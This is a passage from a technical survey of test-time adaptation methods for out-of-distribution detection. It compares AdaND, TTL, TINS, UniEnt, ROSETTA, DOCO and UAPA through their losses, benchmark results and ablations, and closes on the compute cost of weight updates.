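Suppose a picture of a bus has similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 with the phrases for bus, truck and car, and a picture of a tram has 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. With a temperature τ of 0.01, the bus scores 99.7% and the tram 87%. With τ = 1, they score 34.9% and 34.0%, so the bus still ranks higher, but by only 0.9 percentage points.

A detector that learns from its own guesses also needs a cut-off between suspected ID and suspected OOD inputs. AdaND and TTL, the first two methods below, compute it from the stream. They keep up to 512 of the latest scores and choose the cut-off that minimizes the variance of the scores on each side. This works well when the scores form two clusters. But the procedure returns a cut-off even when every input is ID, and the detector then rejects valid inputs.

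### AdaND: a one-layer detector

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) introduced the Adaptive Noise Detector (AdaND) in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*. They first tried updating CLIP itself with methods such as Tent, using MCM to filter out suspected outliers. Most of these methods did worse overall than leaving CLIP unchanged. Some outliers got past the filter, and their gradients were often about ten times as large as those of ID images. As Tent updated CLIP on them, outliers' scores rose until MCM could no longer separate them from ID images.

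AdaND therefore separates the two jobs. Frozen CLIP chooses the class, while a single linear layer decides whether to accept the image. This layer takes the image vector z and produces two logits, one for "ID" and one for "OOD". Its training label is the verdict of frozen CLIP, "ID" if the MCM score is above the adaptive cut-off and "OOD" otherwise, and its loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

L = − log q_y(x)

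where q_y(x) is the probability that the layer gives to the pseudo-label y. AdaND stores image vectors and pseudo-labels in a queue, updates the layer once the queue holds 128 entries, and then empties it. For the first ten updates users still get frozen CLIP's verdict. After that the new layer takes over, with an adaptive cut-off of its own.

A layer trained on CLIP's pseudo-labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves. A likely reason is that MCM reduces each image to one number, while the layer uses the whole vector. If most of the suspected outliers are street scenes, the layer can learn what street scenes have in common and reject those that MCM missed. Errors in the pseudo-labels do less damage if they are scattered rather than systematic.

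On ImageNet with four OOD sets, AdaND cut average FPR95 from 42.7% for MCM to 16.0%, and AUROC rose from 90.8% to 95.6%.

The pseudo-labels must keep coming from the frozen model. When Cao and colleagues generated them with the new layer instead, keeping the backbone frozen, results improved on most ID datasets but fell sharply on a few. On ImageNet, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on ID images and outliers fell from 73.1% to 41.3%. They suspect that errors accumulated because wrong labels shifted the layer, which then produced more wrong labels.

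AdaND also needs protection against streams without outliers, where any image on the rejected side of the cut-off would be a valid one. It therefore adds an image of random noise, labeled "OOD", to the queue after every eighth input.

### TTL: one OOD prompt per class

*TTL* (test-time textual learning; Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) learns phrases that describe the outliers, whereas AdaND learns without CLIP's text encoder. TTL copies each class phrase, keeps the class name in the copy fixed, and trains the vectors that represent the four words "a photo of a". These altered copies are the OOD prompts. The original ID prompts and both encoders stay frozen.

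The probability that an image x is OOD is the share of its total similarity that goes to the OOD prompts:

p(x) = Σ_k s(x, t_k^OOD) / [Σ_k s(x, t_k^ID) + Σ_k s(x, t_k^OOD)]

with s(x, t) = exp(cos(z, t)/τ). At the start both sets of prompts are identical, so p(x) is exactly 1/2 for every image. Training has to pull them apart.

As in AdaND, the pseudo-labels come from a frozen base detector, normally MCM, with an adaptive cut-off. After every 64 images, TTL updates the prompts with a balanced loss:

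L_bal = − (1/π_ID) Σ_ID log(1 − p(x)) − (1/π_OOD) Σ_OOD log p(x)

The first sum runs over the suspected ID images and the second over the suspected outliers, and π_ID and π_OOD are their shares of the batch. With 48 suspected ID images and 16 suspected outliers, each outlier has a weight of 4 and each ID image a weight of 4/3, so both groups have the same total weight.

When outliers are rare, the balancing can give a few mislabeled images too much weight. If MCM rejects two of 64 images, each of the two gets a weight of 32. If both are actually valid pictures of buses, half of the total weight in that update goes to mislabeled images.

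A second loss is meant to limit such damage. TTL applies the adaptive cut-off again, this time to the values of p(x) among the suspected outliers, and splits them into a confident group H and a doubtful group D. The purification loss is

L_pur = − (average p in H − average p in D)

For four suspected outliers with p of 0.62, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.39, the purification loss is −(0.60 − 0.40) = −0.20. Lowering the loss further means raising p for the first two and reducing p for the other two. The doubtful group should contain most of the wrongly rejected ID images. For these images, the purification loss weakens the effect of the wrong label by working against the balanced loss. But it also weakens the effect of the correct label on a real outlier that closely resembles a known class. The full loss is L_bal + 0.5 · L_pur.

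Prompts tuned to one batch may suit the next one badly, so TTL also keeps a bank of up to 2,048 text vectors. After each update it encodes the OOD prompts and ranks their vectors by

− max_c cos(t_c^ID, t^OOD)

which is high when a vector is far from even the most similar ID class. The bank keeps the highest-ranked vectors. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is full after three updates, and from then on a vector stays until one that is less like the ID classes displaces it.

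The final score subtracts an image's greatest similarity to anything in the bank:

S_final(x) = S_base(x) − β · max_j cos(z, t_j^OOD)

A table in the supplement to *TTL* adds the bank term, which would raise the scores of images that resemble the OOD prompts, but the text next to the table describes subtracting it. The constant β is tiny (0.0005 for ImageNet and 0.006 for CIFAR-100) because Ye and colleagues use τ = 1. With τ = 1 and 1,000 classes, all MCM scores lie near 0.001, so even subtracting 0.0001 matters.

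### How well TTL detects outliers

The main benchmark uses ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset and four OOD sets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and a collection of textures. A second benchmark pairs CIFAR-100 with six OOD sets. The baseline is MCM on the same CLIP model.

| | FPR95 with MCM | FPR95 with TTL |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k: iNaturalist | 30.92% | 0.42% |
| ImageNet-1k: SUN | 37.59% | 7.18% |
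| ImageNet-1k: Places | 44.71% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet-1k: textures | 57.85% | 26.39% |
| ImageNet-1k: average | 42.77% | 12.46% |
| CIFAR-100: average | 73.09% | 2.36% |

The best earlier method in the ImageNet comparison was CSP, which uses a fixed list of outside words and makes no updates, at 17.51%. AdaND scored 24.50% in tests by Ye and colleagues, but 16.00% on the same four OOD sets in its own paper. TTL's lead over AdaND is therefore somewhere between 4 and 12 points.

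Removing parts of TTL shows where the improvement comes from:

| Parts in use | Average FPR95, ImageNet-1k | Average FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base detector only | 42.77% | 73.09% |
| Balanced loss | 30.56% | 14.40% |
| Balanced and purification losses | 24.59% | 4.14% |
| Balanced loss and bank | 18.40% | 5.23% |
| All three | 12.46% | 2.36% |

On CIFAR-100, the balanced loss accounts for most of the improvement, while on ImageNet the bank contributes about as much as the loss. The balancing itself matters little in these tests, since the ImageNet average is 14.23% with ordinary cross-entropy. The bank's replacement rule and the starting values of the OOD prompts matter more. If a full bank replaces its vectors at random, FPR95 on ImageNet is 27.29%. On CIFAR-100, starting the OOD prompts with random vectors instead of class names raises FPR95 from 2.36% to 45.29%.

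It is less clear what the prompts learn. Ye and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries closest to the trained vectors and found "wildflowers" and "plants" after a stream with iNaturalist images, and "landscape" and "campsite" after one with SUN images. They take this as evidence that TTL learns what the outliers depict, but the lists also contain "mustache", "unemployment" and "jailbreak", so many of the vectors have no obvious meaning.

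TTL can also make detection worse. In a harder ImageNet test with "near" outliers, which resemble the known classes, MCM had an FPR95 of 84.2% and an AUROC of 69.2%. TTL's updates worsened these to 89.4% and 56.3%, not far from chance. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the base detector, which separates these images too poorly to give useful pseudo-labels. When they replaced MCM with FA, a detector with prompts trained on ID data, TTL improved FPR95 from 69.2% to 56.5%.

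But a weak base detector cannot be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100 with Places365 as the OOD set, MCM's AUROC was only 61.0%, lower than in the failed test, and TTL raised it to 98.0%. Whether the outliers share features may matter more. Scene photographs have many features in common that small pictures of single objects lack, so prompts can learn the shared pattern even from poor labels. Near outliers are scattered among the ID classes and may have no such pattern. An operator cannot easily tell from an unlabeled stream whether its outliers share a pattern.

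### TINS: learning a negative phrase for each suspected outlier

NegLabel, a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues, gives CLIP a list of negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes. An image is a likely outlier if it resembles these words more than the class names. The list is fixed, so it may miss the outliers that arrive during use. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the list during use.

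TINS starts with 2,000 words from WordNet, a large English dictionary database. It chooses those farthest from the in-distribution (ID) prototypes μ_c, the average image vectors for each class. Computing the prototypes takes 16 labeled images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet. AdaND and TTL don't need labeled images.

The score is the share of an image's similarity that goes to the class names rather than the negative labels. If it falls below 0.3, TINS treats the image as a suspected outlier and learns a phrase for it. The phrase is "a photo of" followed by an invented word, whose vector is the only trainable part. TINS starts from the dictionary word that already fits best and takes 30 gradient steps on the loss

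L = 1 − cos(t, z) + 0.3 · (1/C) Σ_c (1 + cos(t, μ_c))

where t is the text vector of the phrase and C is the number of classes. The first part pulls the phrase towards the image. The second pushes it away from the prototypes, in case the image was an unusual bus rather than a tram. TINS then applies a filter. It keeps the phrase only if, for every class, the phrase is less similar to the prototype than the class name is. "A photo of a bus" must fit the average bus better than the new phrase does.

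This protection matters more in TINS than it would in AdaND or TTL, because TINS has no frozen source of pseudo-labels. TINS uses its learned phrases to compute the score that selects the next suspected outliers. A phrase that fits buses would lower the scores of later buses, and some could then fall below 0.3 and produce more such phrases.

Adding phrases causes another problem. Suppose the class names contribute 10 units of similarity to an image's score and 2,000 negative labels contribute 2, which gives a score of 10/12, or 83%. If 2,000 learned phrases contribute 2 more, the score drops to 71%, although nothing about the image has changed. Images that arrive late in the stream would get lower scores than early ones. TINS avoids this by averaging over the negative phrases instead of adding them up. It also shuffles them into groups, computes a score for each group and averages the results:

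S(x) = (1/G) Σ_g P / (P + A_g)

P is the total similarity to the class names, and A_g is the average similarity to the phrases in group g, multiplied by C. Shuffling helps because it spreads the phrases that match an outlier across all groups. With P = 1 and two groups, A_g values of 2 and 0 give a score of 0.67, while values of 1 and 1 give 0.50, which makes the outlier easier to reject.

On the same four ImageNet OOD sets, TINS averaged an FPR95 of 6.72%, compared with 14.04% for InterNeg, an earlier method that also learns phrases during use. On near outliers, TINS had an FPR95 of 57.9% and InterNeg 65.4%, so TINS still accepted more than half of them as in-distribution.

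In the ablation, adding phrases without grouping, shuffling or the separation term in the loss gave an average FPR95 of 44.3%, far worse than the 25.4% of NegLabel's fixed list. Grouping reduced it to 24.0%, and shuffling then reduced it to 9.9%. Adding the separation from ID prototypes, which gives the method its name, brought it down to 6.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from grouping and shuffling, which change how TINS computes the score.

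The published results don't show whether TINS's or TTL's way of learning is better. TINS's 6.72% is much better than TTL's 12.46%, but TTL got that result without a dictionary or labeled images. TTL reached 8.23% with NegLabel as its base detector and 5.88% with FA.

The benefit also shrinks here when outliers are rare, though less than it did for AUTO. With SUN as the OOD set, TINS had an FPR95 of 2.5% when ID and OOD images were equally common and 12.2% when there were 50 ID images for each outlier. NegLabel, which uses a fixed list, had an FPR95 of 20.5% in the standard SUN test.

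### What a frozen backbone protects

AdaND, TTL and TINS never change the image encoder or the phrases for the known classes, so their updates cannot change CLIP's class predictions. An operator can return to the original system by deleting the added layer, prompts or phrases.

Users don't see the predicted class if the detector rejects the picture, however. Cao and colleagues measure accuracy in a way that captures this, by counting a rejected ID image as an error. They tested AdaND on ImageNet images alone and on streams mixed with outliers:

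| Detector | ID images accepted and classified correctly, no outliers in stream | The same, mixed stream | Outliers rejected, mixed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP with adaptive cut-off | 47.7% | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Trained layer, no added noise images | 37.5% | 60.6% | 91.7% |
| Trained layer with noise images (AdaND) | 64.0% | 62.2% | 88.7% |

The class predictions are identical in all three rows, so every difference in the first column comes from rejections. The last row shows that CLIP classifies at least 64.0% of these images correctly. Without noise images, the trained layer must therefore have rejected at least 26 correctly classified images out of every 100 ID images. Frozen CLIP rejected at least 16, so the adaptive cut-off causes part of the problem, but training made it worse. The same happened on all 11 ID datasets that Cao and colleagues tested.

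Noise images fixed this on all 11 datasets, but AdaND sometimes rejected fewer outliers than frozen CLIP. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and Places as the OOD set, AdaND raised the share of ID images accepted and classified correctly from 45.4% to 63.5%, but it rejected 44.2% of the outliers, compared with 64.5% for frozen CLIP.

Such failures do not show up in FPR95 or AUROC, because FPR95 fixes the share of rejected ID inputs at 5% and AUROC uses no threshold. In the introduction's example, a threshold of 5.6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID pictures. If updates lowered every score in the stream by 2, FPR95 would stay at 40% and AUROC at 89%, but an operator who left the threshold at 5.6 would accept only 14 of the ID pictures.

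Ye and colleagues report only FPR95 and AUROC for TTL. Yang, Feng and colleagues do the same for TINS, although they acknowledge that their detector may reject valid inputs. Neither paper gives ID accuracy or the share of ID inputs rejected at a fixed threshold. The AdaND results come closest to measuring these, but they combine rejections and misclassifications in one figure, and the cut-off changes with the stream. Standard benchmarks provide good evidence that the TTL and TINS updates improve the ranking of ID and OOD images, but there is no evidence on how many valid inputs a deployed system would reject.

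A frozen classifier also cannot improve. In another test, Cao and colleagues let Tent update CLIP's normalization layers, but only on images that AdaND had accepted. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the share of ID images accepted and classified correctly rose from 89.3% to 93.6%, while the share of outliers rejected fell from 97.8% to 94.3%. Cao and colleagues attribute the gain to better classification, though fewer rejections could explain part of it. An operator who mainly cares about the known classes might well prefer the updated classifier if the detector keeps most outliers away from it.

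## Adapting to changed conditions while rejecting unknown classes

In open-set test-time adaptation, a network must adapt to changed conditions while rejecting inputs from classes outside its training set. For example, a road camera's network trained on buses but not trams should recognize a bus in fog and reject a tram. Adapting to the fog could help the network recognize the bus, but images of trams are also foggy and often arrive in the same batch.

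Adapting to changed conditions and rejecting unknown classes interfere with each other, as AUTO's failure on corrupted images showed. Severe corruption also harms both classification and OOD detection without any updates. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) tested a Vision Transformer on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. The network classified 49.8% of the ID images correctly, and its AUROC averaged 68.0% on six OOD sets with the same corruptions.

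Many comparisons follow a test design from OSTTA, a method that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) applied this design to CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Each batch held 100 ID images and 100 outliers, which were images of house numbers with the same corruptions. The network made predictions on each batch before updating its weights, and it went through all 15 corruptions at full strength without a reset. ID accuracy in these tests covers all ID images, including those that a threshold would reject.

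### What outliers do to Tent

Tent improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when all images are in-distribution (ID), but it does worse than the original network when the stream includes outliers. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ID accuracy of 85.85% for Tent without outliers, compared with 81.73% for the original network. With outliers, Tent's accuracy was 79.38%, and AUROC fell from 77.89% to 65.39%.

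Gao and colleagues blame both parts of Tent, normalization and entropy minimization. Tent normalizes with the batch mean and standard deviation, which outliers distort. Suppose that in one channel the foggy ID images average 1 and the outliers average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. In a batch of only ID images, normalization would turn a typical value of 1 into 0. In an equal mix, the batch mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the same value becomes about −0.9, and later layers receive values unlike those they were trained on, even for ordinary buses. Entropy minimization then raises the model's confidence in its predictions for trams as well as buses.

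Their results suggest that entropy minimization causes most of the drop in ID accuracy and AUROC. When they used the statistics of the mixed batch but trained nothing, ID accuracy rose to 84.20% and AUROC to 80.40%, so the distorted statistics were still better than the outdated ones. When Tent added gradient steps, both figures fell below those of the original network.

The Vision Transformer results support the same conclusion. The network's layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation within each image, so outliers elsewhere in the batch cannot distort them. Tent still failed, with accuracy on ImageNet-C falling from 58.1% without outliers to 22.4% when half the stream was OOD. The supplement to *Back to Source* gives Tent's accuracy at smaller OOD shares, 51.2% with 10% outliers and 30.0% with 30%.

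Accuracy also depended on the kind of outlier. In the half-OOD streams, it fell to 3.8% with textures but was 55.3% with SSB-Hard, a set of classes closely related to those in ImageNet. Perhaps an image from a related class changes the weights much as an ID image would, while a texture pushes them in an arbitrary direction. If so, the outliers that are easiest to detect may do the most harm when a method fails to filter them out.

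OSTTA protects the network by excluding from the update any image on which the adapted network is less confident than the original. On CIFAR-10-C this raised ID accuracy to 84.44%, but the AUROC for detecting unknown classes was 72.74%, still below the original network's 77.89%.

### UniEnt: opposite updates for the two groups

Gao and colleagues' UniEnt splits each batch into presumed ID and presumed OOD images. It then makes the network more confident about the first group and less confident about the second, combining Tent's loss with one similar to AUTO's.

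The split uses a frozen copy of the original network. Let z₀(x) be the feature vector that this copy computes for image x, and w_c the final layer's weights for class c, which serve as a prototype, or typical example, of the class. The score is

s(x) = max_c cos(z₀(x), w_c)

UniEnt rescales the scores in each batch to the range 0 to 1 and fits two bell curves to them. It then computes π(x), the probability that an image's score belongs to the curve with the higher mean. Images with π(x) of at least 0.5 count as ID and the rest as OOD. Like the adaptive cut-offs of AdaND and TTL, this procedure looks for two groups even when a batch contains only one.

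With H for entropy, as before, the loss is

L = mean_ID H(p(x)) − λ₁ · mean_OOD H(p(x)) − λ₂ · H(p̄)

The first term lowers entropy on presumed ID images, and the second raises it on presumed OOD images. The last term, where p̄ is the average prediction over the whole batch, discourages the network from minimizing entropy by predicting the same class for every image. If the network predicts "bus" with full confidence for all three images in a batch, H(p̄) is 0. If it predicts "bus", "car" and "truck", each with full confidence, the individual entropies are still 0, but H(p̄) is log 3, or about 1.1.

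A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the hard split with weights:

L = mean_all [π(x) − λ₁ · (1 − π(x))] · H(p(x)) − λ₂ · H(p̄)

UniEnt+ pushes predictions towards confidence at almost full strength for images with π(x) near 1, and away from confidence with strength close to λ₁ for images with π(x) near 0. The direction changes at π(x) = λ₁/(1 + λ₁). The main results for Tent on CIFAR-100-C correspond to λ₁ = 0.2, so UniEnt+ maximizes entropy only when π(x) is below 1/6. An image with π(x) = 0.3 is probably an outlier but still gets a weak push towards confidence.

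Gao and colleagues added the parts of UniEnt to Tent one at a time on CIFAR-10-C:

| Update | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize entropy on all images (Tent) | 79.38% | 65.39% | 95.94% |
| Minimize it on presumed ID images only | 85.04% | 81.80% | 68.89% |
| Also maximize it on presumed OOD images (UniEnt) | 84.31% | 92.28% | 36.74% |

Excluding presumed outliers from the update restores accuracy. Adding entropy maximization then greatly improves detection but lowers accuracy by 0.7 points.

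The weight λ₂ needs to be chosen carefully because it can greatly affect ID accuracy. When Gao and colleagues combined UniEnt with OSTTA on CIFAR-100-C, raising λ₂ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut ID accuracy from 58.69% to 43.89%. With Tent as the base method, the same change lowered it by less than 3 points. Without labels for the stream, an operator could not measure either drop.

### ROSETTA: where the two entropy goals conflict

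Zhao and colleagues argue that UniEnt's two goals conflict because its split between ID and OOD images is unreliable. Corruption makes many ID images look like outliers, and even the best possible threshold puts a notable share of images in the wrong group. If one image of a bus in fog is assigned to the ID group and another to the OOD group, the update pushes the network to be more confident about the first and less confident about the second, although both pass through the same weights.

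Their other objection concerns the length of the feature vectors. Leaving out the bias, a constant that the final layer may add, the logit for class c is

f_c(x) = ‖w_c‖ · ‖z(x)‖ · cos θ_c

where ‖·‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector and θ_c is the angle between the features and the weights for class c. Test-time updates leave w_c fixed. The network can therefore become more confident by turning z(x) towards the right class, or simply by making z(x) longer. If a picture has logits of 2, 1 and 0, its top probability is 67%. Doubling the length of z(x) gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 and a top probability of 87%, with no new evidence about what the picture shows.

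On CIFAR-10-C, feature norms stayed stable without adaptation and grew steadily under entropy minimization. They grew for all inputs, even though Zhao and colleagues minimized entropy only on images presumed to be in-distribution. The updates change weights shared by all inputs, so increasing the feature norms of a known class, such as buses, tends to increase those of an unknown class, such as trams.

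This explains part of the problem, but perhaps less than Zhao and colleagues suggest. If all features grew by the same factor, most ID images would still score above most outliers, and AUROC would change little. Tent lowers AUROC by more than that, so outlier scores must rise relative to ID scores.

Zhao and colleagues propose ROSETTA, which keeps UniEnt's entropy minimization on presumed ID images but replaces the maximization with two other losses. The angular loss rewards direction instead of length:

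L_ang = mean_ID [1 − cos(z(x), μ_c)]

Here c is the class that the network predicts for x, and μ_c is a prototype of that class. The prototypes start as the final layer's weights. After each batch, the new prototype is 99.5% the old one and 0.5% the average features of presumed ID images in that class. Doubling z(x) leaves the cosine unchanged, so the network can reduce this loss only by changing the angle between z(x) and μ_c.

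For presumed outliers, the feature-norm loss asks for short vectors:

L_norm = mean_OOD Σ_j |z_j(x)|

The sum is taken over the absolute values of the features. Shrinking the features moves the logits towards zero. Halving the tram's features, for example, changes its logits from 2, 0 and 0 to 1, 0 and 0. The probability of "bus" falls from 79% to 58% and the energy score from 2.24 to 1.55, so the tram becomes easier to reject.

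If the picture was a bus after all, "bus" stays the top class as long as all the logits shrink by the same factor. That may be why a wrong split does less harm here than with entropy maximization. But the gradient of the loss pulls every nonzero feature towards zero at the same rate, so small features vanish before large ones. This can change the vector's direction, and with it the predicted class.

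The full loss is

L = L_ent + λ_ang · L_ang + λ_norm · L_norm

where L_ent is UniEnt's loss without the maximization term. As in Tent, only the batch normalization parameters change. Entropy minimization remains in the loss, so the pressure towards longer features does too. The angular loss only adds a reason to improve the angle as well.

### How much ROSETTA improves on UniEnt

Zhao and colleagues combined ROSETTA with three base methods: Tent, OSTTA and EATA. EATA, by Niu and colleagues (2022), updates only on varied inputs for which the model's predictions are confident, and it penalizes changes to weights that mattered in training. The outliers for ImageNet-C were corrupted images from ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images to fool ImageNet classifiers.

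| Method | ID accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | ID accuracy, ImageNet-C | AUROC, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.73% | 77.89% | 28.21% | 49.63% |
| Tent | 79.38% | 65.39% | 45.82% | 51.34% |
| Tent + UniEnt | 84.31% | 92.28% | 47.53% | 56.33% |
| Tent + UniEnt+ | 84.03% | 93.18% | 46.87% | 55.86% |
| Tent + ROSETTA | 84.34% | 93.75% | 48.01% | 57.35% |
| EATA | 80.92% | 84.32% | 51.40% | 53.10% |
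| EATA + UniEnt+ | 85.18% | 96.97% | 51.57% | 59.45% |
| EATA + ROSETTA | 85.42% | 97.53% | 50.65% | 60.37% |
| OSTTA | 84.44% | 72.74% | 47.91% | 52.93% |
| OSTTA + UniEnt+ | 84.30% | 97.38% | 47.47% | 55.67% |
| OSTTA + ROSETTA | 85.56% | 96.12% | 47.95% | 57.70% |

With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, ROSETTA raises AUROC by 28 points, but UniEnt had already achieved nearly all of that gain. ROSETTA improves on UniEnt by 0.03 points of accuracy and on UniEnt+ by 0.57 points of AUROC. The large gain comes from splitting the batch into two groups and treating them differently, which all these methods do.

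UniEnt+ outperformed ROSETTA in some tests. With OSTTA as the base method on CIFAR-10-C, UniEnt+ had a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95 (11.56% versus 18.96%). On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA slightly lowered EATA's accuracy, while UniEnt+ raised it.

Every detector performed poorly on ImageNet-C. AUROC stayed below 61% and FPR95 above 93%, close to the 95% FPR95 expected from random scores. Adaptation raised classification accuracy from 28% to about 50%, but the updates would have almost no benefit for an operator who needs to reject images like these.

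The two goals also conflict in ROSETTA. Without the feature-norm loss, Tent with ROSETTA reached 85.66% accuracy and an AUROC of 85.63% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding that loss raised AUROC to 93.75% but lowered accuracy to 84.34%. The trade is probably worthwhile in most uses, but the feature-norm loss reduced accuracy more than entropy maximization did in the earlier UniEnt test.

When the stream contains no outliers, every input in the OOD group is there by mistake. In this setting, plain Tent was more accurate than ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C (85.85% against 84.01%) but less accurate on ImageNet-C (45.93% against 46.99%), where UniEnt+ dropped to 39.96%. This supports the argument that entropy maximization is risky when the split is wrong.

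The small differences in the table, such as a lead of half a point, are weak evidence of which loss is better, because some results changed far more in a later comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the methods on CIFAR-10-C with the same type of network but batches of 100 images instead of 200. UniEnt's AUROC was almost unchanged at 92.15%, but ROSETTA's was only 85.06%. That is close to the 85.63% that Zhao and colleagues measured without the feature-norm loss, so the two tests may have weighted this loss differently. EATA on its own fell from 84.32% to 55.43%.

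### Segmentation, video and sound

Networks for road scenes usually perform segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel. ATTA (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) uses features of the whole image to estimate whether conditions have changed, adapts the network accordingly, and then looks for unknown objects pixel by pixel. It improved several existing detectors on road-scene benchmarks with and without changed conditions.

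Zhao and colleagues also tested ROSETTA on segmentation. They took a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and adapted it to fog, night, rain and snow with a single pass over 400 images per condition. ROSETTA's mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, was 58.92% in rain and 57.41% in snow, compared with 58.68% and 57.16% for Tent. Its gains over Tent in fog and at night were even smaller. These figures cover only known classes, so they don't show whether the updates helped to reject unknown objects.

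AEO, by Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), adapts networks that combine several modalities, such as video and sound. It compares the entropy of each prediction with a fixed threshold, then lowers entropy for presumed ID inputs and raises it for presumed outliers. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a network trained on videos of humans to recognize actions such as jumping. The network then had to recognize those actions in animals, with kitchen videos as outliers. AEO raised AUROC from 45.90% to 75.09% and accuracy from 57.28% to 59.93%. Adding ROSETTA's losses brought AUROC to 78.16% and left accuracy unchanged.

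In the same tests, UniEnt's results depended heavily on the change of conditions. Its AUROC was 79.28% when the network moved from cartoons to animals, higher than AEO's or ROSETTA's, but 31.86% when it moved from humans to cartoons. In the second case, the unadapted network scored only 22.49%, which means it usually ranked outliers above ID videos. A method that uses such a network to separate outliers from ID videos therefore starts with most of them misclassified.

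### *Back to Source*: undoing the corruption

The methods so far change how confident the network is. *Back to Source*, by Yang, Chen and Huang, proposes DOCO, which is instead designed to remove the fog's effect from the features. If it works, the final layer receives features for foggy buses and trams that resemble those for buses and trams without fog, which makes the trams easier to reject.

DOCO works on Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. It adds eight trainable vectors, the prompt, to this input and freezes everything else. For each batch, it computes features with the current prompt and splits the images into two clusters by their distance from the nearest class prototype. It then answers for the presumed ID images and takes one gradient step on the loss

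L = ‖m − m_train‖ + ‖s − s_train‖ + 0.5 · L_struct

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the features over the presumed ID images. DOCO computes the targets m_train and s_train before deployment from 300 unlabeled training images. Finally, DOCO runs the presumed outliers through the network again with the new prompt and scores them. These outliers benefit from the update but don't contribute to it, so the update involves no entropy maximization that could cause a conflict.

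Matching the mean and standard deviation could distort the features if a batch contained only buses, because the features would then differ from the training average due to the class mix as well as the fog. L_struct reduces this risk by penalizing changes in the cosine similarity between every pair of presumed ID images when the prompt is added. The prompt can therefore shift all features together more easily than it can rearrange them.

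On ImageNet-C with half the stream OOD, DOCO reached an average ID accuracy of 61.5% and an AUROC of 82.7%, compared with 57.8% and 77.0% for UniEnt. AUROC reached at most about 61% in ROSETTA's ImageNet-C tests, which used a ResNet-50 and a particularly difficult OOD set. DOCO's higher score means that this ceiling doesn't apply to ImageNet-C in general. DOCO's AUROC also varied widely between OOD sets. It was 95.7% on iNaturalist but 65.9% on SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble the known ones.

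DOCO seems to depend less on a good split than the entropy methods do. Yang, Chen and Huang report the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC, which was 70.1% for the full method. When they trained the prompt on the whole mixed batch, with no split and no second run for outliers, it was still 67.6%, above UniEnt's 65.4%. Removing L_struct as well lowered it to 64.0%. Pulling a tram's features towards the training average apparently does less harm than making the network confident that the tram is a bus, at least while L_struct limits the distortion.

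### Keeping both entropy goals with better prototypes

Unlike ROSETTA, Hu and colleagues' UAPA keeps UniEnt's entropy minimization and maximization and tries to improve the split and the features.

For the split, UAPA combines two measures. One is the distance from the nearest class prototype, computed with a frozen copy of the network as in UniEnt. The other is an uncertainty value from the adapted network's logits:

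U(x) = K / Σ_c [softplus(f_c(x)) + 1]

K is the number of classes, and softplus(f) = log(1 + exp(f)) is a smooth function that is close to 0 for very negative logits and close to f for large ones. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give an uncertainty of 0.46, while 7, 5 and 5 give 0.15, although softmax gives both the same probabilities. Like the energy score, U(x) depends on the overall level of the logits. UAPA rescales U(x) within each batch, takes a weighted average of the two measures and treats images whose average is above a fixed threshold as outliers.

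UAPA also maintains a second set of prototypes, which it updates with features from the stream. It collects the features of presumed ID images by predicted class and updates the prototypes after every ten batches that contain such images. An additional loss pulls each presumed ID image towards the prototype of its predicted class and away from the others, using a softmax over cosine similarities like the one in MCM. For presumed outliers, the loss reduces the similarity to the nearest prototype.

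With Tent as the base method, UAPA reached 84.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with an AUROC of 96.18% and an FPR95 of 13.57%. That AUROC is higher than the 93.75% reported in ROSETTA's paper, so entropy maximization doesn't rule out good detection. The new split contributes little to the AUROC, which was still 95.67% when Hu and colleagues replaced the split with UniEnt's bell curves. Without the additional prototype loss, AUROC was 93.28%.

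UAPA is much less successful when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Hu and colleagues also split CIFAR's own classes, with four known classes for every unknown one. On the corrupted images, UAPA raised the AUROC from the original network's 46.75% to 64.30%, the best result in the comparison, but its FPR95 was still 88%.

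## How much time and memory an update takes, and what delay does to a stream

A detector that updates its weights at inference spends time on each update that a fixed detector could spend on the next input. The delay depends on which weights the method trains, how many gradient steps it takes and how often an input triggers an update. If inputs arrive whether or not the detector is ready, the delay also affects how many it can answer in time.

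### Counting the operations

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer with m inputs and n outputs multiplies its input vector x by an n × m matrix of weights W, which takes mn multiplications. In the backward pass, the layer receives g, the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, and computes up to two products from it:

gradient for the weights = g xᵀ

gradient for the input = Wᵀ g

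Each product takes another mn multiplications. The weight update uses the first product, and the second becomes g for the preceding layer. When every layer is trainable, the backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

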